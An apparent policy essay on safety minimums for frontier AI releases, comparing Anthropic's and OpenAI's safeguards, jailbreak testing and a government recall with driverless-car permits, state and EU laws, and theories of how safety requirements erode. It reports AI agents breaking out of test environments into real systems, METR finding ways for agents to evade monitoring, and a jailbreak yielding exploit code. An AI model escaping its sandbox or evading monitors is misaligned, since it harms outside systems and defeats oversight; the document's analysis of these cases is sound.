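On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this class. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, repeated that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" such safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and declared its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed position.

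Anthropic may have been close to finishing. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch. But because it had never defined "strong enough", nobody outside the company could tell what had changed between 2 June and 9 June, or whether the launch date had influenced the judgement.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to Glasswing partners on the same day without the cybersecurity safeguards. In Fable 5, filters called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, and sent most biology and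 chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, because it preferred releasing early with overly broad safeguards to releasing later with precise ones.

Anthropic also published evidence that the safeguards worked:

- A public reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
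- Other outside testers found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in "a brief initial testing window".

The institute's result deserved more weight. If skilled testers make progress in a short time, the obvious next step is to give them more time, and a written minimum could have required this before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may well have been good enough, but Anthropic, like OpenAI with Astra, decided what was good enough after seeing the results.

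### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

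The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

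Anthropic then tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the government had recalled Fable 5 for a capability that was already widely available. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

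This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which had every reason to play down the jailbreak. But the dispute would have been difficult to settle even with all the facts, because neither side had a published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

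- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could discover it

A scale like this could set a safety minimum, such as a rule that a developer cannot release a model with any known jailbreak above a certain score. Anthropic proposes to use this one only to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks discovered after release.

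The episode did show one advantage of hosting a model over publishing its weights. Anthropic withdrew both models the day it received the order, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2 after publishing its weights.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It also relaxed one of the earlier restrictions, and Fable 5.1 now allows some vulnerability discovery in source code, according to the models' system card. Anthropic had promised in June to narrow the safeguards when it could, and the change benefits defenders. But without a published minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is giving up protection that is necessary.

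### What the defenders fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that in the first weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in the browser two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

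Progress was much slower in open-source software, which companies everywhere use but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Part of the secrecy was justified, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Software researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before revealing a flaw. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began, so even a flaw reported on the first day could still have been within that period.

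The backlog has grown since. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records after nearly five months. Newer figures on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) cover all Claude models and all severity levels.

| Open-source findings | About five months in | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
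| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Known to be patched, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 |

In roughly two months, Claude models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, while maintainers fixed about 200. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, and about 4,460 of these had no known patch. At that rate of around 100 fixes a month, fixing them all would take more than three and a half years. This estimate is crude because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms or describe bugs that nobody needs to fix.

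Garrity also found discrepancies in the records. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger. They suggest that the early totals overstated the number of dangerous flaws, though outside firms confirmed that more than 90% of the findings they reviewed were real.

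The head start therefore helped organisations with large security teams far more than it helped volunteers. Anthropic recognised this early and donated $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch, but that was 4% of what it had committed in usage credits. More of the money should probably have gone to people who could check and fix flaws, because they were in short supply.

### Who had access

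*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the US policy institute IAPS, described Project Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That was a little unfair even in April, and by June Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, about one in a thousand of them had been offered access.

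It made sense to begin with the largest companies because a fix in Windows or the Linux kernel protects millions of people who never use the model. Every additional user also makes theft or misuse more likely. But a private company was choosing which hospitals and banks could use the best available tool to examine their own software, and those left out had no right of appeal. The US government then also gained a say. When it began to relax its controls on 26 June, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while partners abroad had to wait. In October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, which is fairer than selection by invitation.

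Restricting customer access also does not contain the model during the developer's own work. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The danger from OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also arose in testing. A safety minimum for the first stage would therefore have to cover the isolation of the test environment too.

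### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was ready sooner than that, and cleared Astra for release less than five months after Project Glasswing began.

But a competitor that catches up does not necessarily end the defenders' head start. OpenAI also restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group at first, and Anthropic kept most of the hacking ability away from the public when it released Fable 5. The head start ends when attackers can use such a model without effective safeguards. That could happen if someone finds a serious jailbreak or steals a model. It could also happen if a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can then remove the safeguards themselves.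 A company cannot prevent another developer from doing this by restricting access to its own model.

A delay of a few months is still worth having if defenders use it well. Mozilla's 271 fixes, for example, will protect Firefox users whatever other developers release. But the delay may be too short to fix the thousands of open-source flaws that are still unpatched.

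## Gates held by outsiders: driverless-car permits and frontier AI laws

In California, no company can offer driverless rides until a state agency is satisfied that its cars are safe enough, and the agency can withdraw permission within days. The three American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and give no official control over releases. The European Union can order a model off the market but does not approve models before release.

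### Three permits and a licence to charge fares

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced updated rules in April and described the order of the permits.

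| Stage | Who grants it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Insurance and trained test drivers |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless tests, a safety case, and a year's data on collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |
| Charging for driverless rides | Utilities commission | A deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

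A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a safety case to cover the driving system's AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, among other things. The DMV can ask outside experts to check it.

A permit covers only the conditions the company has listed, such as areas, types of road and weather, and the cars must be unable to drive themselves outside those conditions. Each expansion is an increment with its own gate, because the company needs new approval, an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles before it can add an area, type of road or model of car, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

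The required mileage is a minimum amount of experience, and meeting it is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same rate would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance. To be 95% confident of beating the human rate, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

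The actual safety minimum is the DMV's approval test, under which the department must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules set no numerical limit, so the decision depends on judgement, as does OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but the DMV's officials do not work for the company they are judging.

### Waymo's expansion, 2022 to 2026

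Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has passed these gates several times. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates.

| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's request to the commission | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
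| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The commission reviews the passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car and what happens if someone hostile approaches it. Before the latest approval, staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected people during major disruptions. Waymo answered within two weeks, and the commission took another three months to decide.

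When two agencies control separate gates, each can treat new evidence as the other's responsibility. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as evidence. It also wanted cities to have a say. Commission staff ruled both points out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety and the commission had already rejected a local veto. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut, and staff had no authority to reopen that decision. They did ask Waymo about disruptions, but only as part of the passenger plan.

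### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is 841 fewer injury crashes. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

The company adjusts the figure for human drivers to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report. The adjustment for unreported crashes is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%.

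Independent support also comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The second reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the federal system did not require companies to report mileage and only Waymo had volunteered it. The institute's president concluded that the data were not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, though California's new rules do require mileage data.

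The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets is strong, but narrower than the headline figure suggests. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and is still too limited to reveal a difference in deaths alone. The human average is also not a demanding standard, because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

The more serious limitation for a gate is that the figures combine every version of the software. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and had driven 10 million of the 271 million miles, the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point. Waymo decides beforehand whether a new version is safe enough, using its own criteria rather than these figures.

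### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones well before the ban. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026, told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed them later in the year.

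Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department acted because cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective steps and restrictions.

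Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It therefore would not have counted against the company in its comparison of injury crashes, even if the comparison had covered freeways, and a regulator that looked only at the 82% figure would have had no reason to act.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. In 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

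The DMV restricted Waymo more narrowly. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction covered the deployment and driverless-testing permits. Waymo therefore had to return to the first stage on California's freeways, testing with a person behind the wheel, but its city rides continued. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in three states where the DMV has no authority.

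Two federal recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet. The DMV's rules also allow it to suspend any car with an open recall of its driving system, so it could probably have stopped the city service too, though the record on city streets would have made that hard to justify.

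Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not announced a pass mark, but one would be useful because an earlier fix failed. For example, if the cars stayed out of 300 varied test closures in a row, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than one in a hundred similar closures.

### SB 53: a legal duty to keep one's own promises

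California regulates frontier AI very differently. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which capability thresholds they use, how they protect model weights and who makes the decisions. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

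SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it sets no level of protection and gives no official the power to stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to these requirements. If a developer wrote that its safeguards must block 95% of attempts to obtain weapons advice, the state could enforce that minimum, but it would have little to enforce if the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards". The law could therefore discourage developers from putting numbers in their frameworks.

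Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, after a significant change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent this. Companies can also keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for the law, as OpenAI does with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder to enforce.

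Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face, over which California is now suing OpenAI, injured nobody. It might still qualify under the part of the definition covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

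### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, the act lets developers write their own minimums and change them on much the same terms.

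The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is close to the test that the DMV applies to cars. Before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this safety minimum and brought the law closer to SB 53. One weakness of the prohibition was that the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgement only afterwards.

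Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also starts in 2027, but it adds a stronger check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover violations of a company's own rules that the company might not report. But if the law contains no standard of its own, an auditor will find it much harder to object that those rules are too weak. SB 315 also appears to leave the release decision with the developer.

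### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act sets no numerical safety minimum. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

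The code is the closest of these documents to a system of minimums. Each signatory must set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The developer chooses the criteria and judges whether the model meets them, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the developer changes the framework, it must record what changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. The change does not need the AI Office's approval, but the office can challenge a framework it considers inadequate.

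The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn or recalled. Like California's DMV, the Commission can withdraw permission, but it has no power to grant it. Withdrawal is of little use once a model's weights have been published, as GPT-2's were.

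| Law | Does it set a safety minimum? | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, it enforces the developer's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it enforces the developer's own framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not, but it adds independent audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act and code | A general duty to reduce risk; under the code, developers write the criteria | Yes, but without routine approval beforehand |

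Testing is another gap in the act. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. California, by contrast, requires companies to have a permit even to test driverless cars on public roads.

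### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, but its deadlines are much earlier than those in Illinois. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

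The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors will apply. This may not matter if the standards are specific. But controls such as who signs a decision and how staff raise concerns are different from a safety minimum, so a company could pass an audit of them while releasing a model with weak safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

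Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope may matter more than the redactions. METR's remit for investigating the Hugging Face break-in excluded most of the earlier warnings.

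METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described three weeks of earlier tests at OpenAI by two researchers with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. An outsider with only the published documents could hardly have found this.

These evaluators can warn a company about a serious fault, and later warn the public, but each company's leaders still decide whether and when to release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a government agency that can give the bank orders.

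### Objections to regulators and to self-judgement

Opponents of outside gates argue that regulators are too slow, and California's record partly supports them. The commission's latest approval for Waymo came nearly nine months after the DMV's, though Waymo took two of those months to apply. The DMV adopted its new rules about a year after the first public comments. In roughly the same period, Anthropic went from first applying its level-3 safeguards to building a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly.

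If Waymo's figures are right and its rides replace ordinary driving, delay also leads to about three more injury crashes for every million miles of rides that an agency postpones. Waymo cites modelling by RAND to argue that deploying cars before they are perfect prevents more harm overall than waiting. The argument is good for cars because a failure usually affects a few people and regulators can compare crash rates. It applies less well to an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm from a single failure could outweigh years of benefits.

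The DMV withdrew permission much faster than the state granted it, barring Waymo from freeways six days after the Route 101 incident. An AI regulator could likewise combine quick approval for small changes with a power to stop use immediately. It would still need staff who understood the models well enough to judge how serious a problem like Fable 5's jailbreak was.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies come to influence the agencies that regulate them. The DMV relies heavily on safety cases and data that the companies supply, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* records changes the agency made after industry comments. The change it explains most clearly, renaming the permit applications at each stage, is harmless. The freeway ban is also some evidence against capture, since the DMV acted against the state's leading driverless-car company. The risk may be greater in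 AI because so few people outside the developers have worked with the most capable models.

The case against letting firms judge themselves is stronger because it rests on past events, such as Anthropic's sudden confidence in Fable 5's safeguards and OpenAI's late standard for Astra. In both cases the people deciding had a product to launch. Supporters of self-assessment reply that developers know their models best and would lose customers after a disaster. Waymo also knew its cars best and had a strong commercial reason to keep them out of construction zones, but it resumed freeway rides before fixing the problem.

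## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases, people under pressure from a deadline or a competitor weakened a requirement or the evidence behind it. They did this by changing the test, postponing it or never setting a number, and seldom by just lowering the number.

| Case | Minimum | Who could change it | Deadline or other pressure | What gave way | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
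| Pentagon buying policy since 2000 | Separate minimums for each increment; mature technology at the start | The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Programme schedules and budgets | Officials accepted plans instead of evidence | The method itself, in a few programmes such as the Small Diameter Bomb |
| Missile defence, Block 2004 | None for deployment | The agency's director, who set the goals | Fielding had to begin in 2004 | Quantities, flight tests and quality checks | Classified performance goals, though nobody could tell whether the system met them |
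| V-22 | 13 key performance parameters, with no overall limit on accidents | The Navy, through waivers | Production decision in December 2000 | 70 of 103 planned test conditions; dozens of waived deficiencies | All 13 parameters |
| F-35 | Radius of 590 nautical miles (F-35A); take-off in 550 feet (F-35B) | Joint Requirements Oversight Council | Dates for combat readiness; rising costs | The flight profile, the take-off limit and many weapons tests | The Air Force's demand for five fixes |
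| Anthropic's policy | Matching safeguards at each capability threshold, or a pause | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Thresholds that models might soon cross; competitors | The promise to pause | The level-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Release dates; competitors | Testing time, according to press reports; a standard for Astra before OpenAI built it | Delays to parts of Astra's development |
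| GPT-2 and Claude Mythos | No numerical condition for wider access | The developer | Competitors with similar models | Time for defenders to fix flaws | Anthropic's ability to withdraw a hosted model within a day |
| Driverless cars in California | No "unreasonable risk", plus a required test mileage | DMV | Waymo's expansion | Waymo resumed freeway rides before fixing a known fault | The DMV's power to withdraw permission |
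| State laws on frontier AI | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The developer | Competitors | Anthropic's promise to pause, which SB 53 did not protect | The duty to publish changes |

The requirements that stayed in place under pressure, such as the Air Force's five fixes and Anthropic's level-3 safeguards, were mostly specific and affordable. Requirements were also more likely to stay in place when the people enforcing them would suffer from a failure, as Air Force pilots would have, or had no product to launch, like the DMV. But meeting a requirement does not guarantee safety. The V-22 met all 13 of its key parameters in the year that two crashes killed 23 Marines.

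Auditors and investigators examine programmes that go wrong more often than those that go well, so the cases show how minimum requirements erode but not how often this happens.

### Seven routes of erosion

The cases contain seven ways to weaken a minimum:

- Nobody sets one. Block 2004 had goals but no performance condition for deployment.
- The approver relaxes the value, as when the F-35B's take-off limit rose from 550 feet to 600.
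- The value stays the same but the test gets easier, as with the F-35A's flight profile.
- The developer runs fewer tests. V-22 pilots flew 33 of 103 planned test conditions.
- An official grants a waiver, which leaves the written requirement in place for everyone else.
- The programme defers unmet work to a later increment, as the F-35 programme did with its weapons tests.
- The developer turns a commitment into an aspiration, as Anthropic did when it moved its strongest security standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

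AI frameworks add an eighth route, because a capability threshold determines which safety minimum applies. A developer can keep the minimum unchanged and redefine the threshold so that fewer models reach it.

Some of these routes leave a much clearer record than others. A waiver is signed and dated, and a lowered value appears in the next version of the document, where readers who have the old version can see the change. A test that nobody ran leaves almost no record, which is why vortex ring state never appeared among the V-22's waivers. Strict rules on waivers may therefore just put pressure on programs to cut tests instead, unless the gatekeeper also controls the test plan.

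### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept a known fault before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the records showed that NASA consistently followed its own decision procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called NASA's acceptance of the fault "normalization of deviance".

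The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that hot gas eroded during launch. The design did not allow for any erosion. When it first occurred, engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and let the shuttle fly again. That decision became a precedent. They compared later damage with what the shuttle had already survived instead of with the original design, so each safe return made the fault seem more normal.

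Vaughan's *System Effects* describes two other conditions that kept this going. The launch schedule left no time for thorough analysis of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on information from the project groups whose judgement they were checking, a condition Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". NASA's flight readiness review was formal, adversarial and open to all, but it repeatedly approved the accepted fault.

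The pattern recurred before the 2003 loss of Columbia, which was fatally damaged by foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a large piece of foam had struck a booster in October 2002, but managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam losses. They deferred corrective action by setting its deadline after the next launch, then moving it beyond the following flight, which was Columbia's last. The report is not independent support for the theory, however, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

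Waivers accumulated in the same way. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that Columbia took off with 1,672 waived flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger had. A review later cut the total number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of those it removed were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew, so the original total exaggerated the danger. But the long list was a hazard too, because no manager could keep track of so many accepted risks.

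Vaughan's account fits OpenAI's response to its agents' message board in June 2026, when staff saw something the test was supposed to prevent and decided the test could continue. It fits the V-22 less well. The Inspector General concluded that officials had accepted a higher risk to avoid delay, so they had not simply come to see the risk as normal.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

Pressure plays a larger part in the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's theory. In any job, people have some freedom in how they do the work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that managers push them to cut costs and that they themselves look for ways to save effort. Together these pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation, often without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk.

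Several layers of protection can hide this movement. If one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure or has a reason to repair it. Rasmussen's main example was a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to save time or money and unable to see how small the safety margin had become.

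Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, because people adapt to it and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. For AI, this supports measuring each safeguard separately. If filters stop an attack that the model should have refused, the developer needs to count the missed refusal as a failure, even though no harm resulted.

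*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The result shows that the theory is coherent, but it is not evidence that real companies behave this way, because the modellers built Rasmussen's pressures into the simulation.

### Small steps at many gates

Even if a waiver is unlikely at any one gate, it becomes likely over many gates. If a gatekeeper grants waivers at 10% of gates and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one waiver in ten gates is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

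Small reductions accumulate too. Cutting a minimum by 5% of its current value at each of ten gates leaves it at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original value. A requirement that safeguards block 95% of attempts to get weapons advice would fall to 57%, allowing 43 in 100 attempts to succeed instead of 5.

Real decisions are not independent. If the first waiver sets a precedent and raises the chance of a waiver at each later gate from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one waiver in ten gates is still 65%, but the average number rises from 1.0 to 1.7. Differences between gatekeepers can lower the chance of any waiver without changing the overall rate. If half of gatekeepers never grant waivers and the rest grant them at 20% of gates, the overall rate is still 10%, but only 45% of gatekeepers would grant any waiver in ten gates.

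The simplest remedy is to compare each proposed value with the original as well as with the previous one. A rule that sent any total reduction above 10% to a higher authority would apply to the third cut, which brings the total to 14%. GAO followed the same principle when it insisted on judging Block 2004 against the 2003 goals. This comparison matters more for AI than for weapons because a developer that releases a model every few months will reach its tenth gate much sooner than a weapons program will.

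### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing developers would give up. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

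A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

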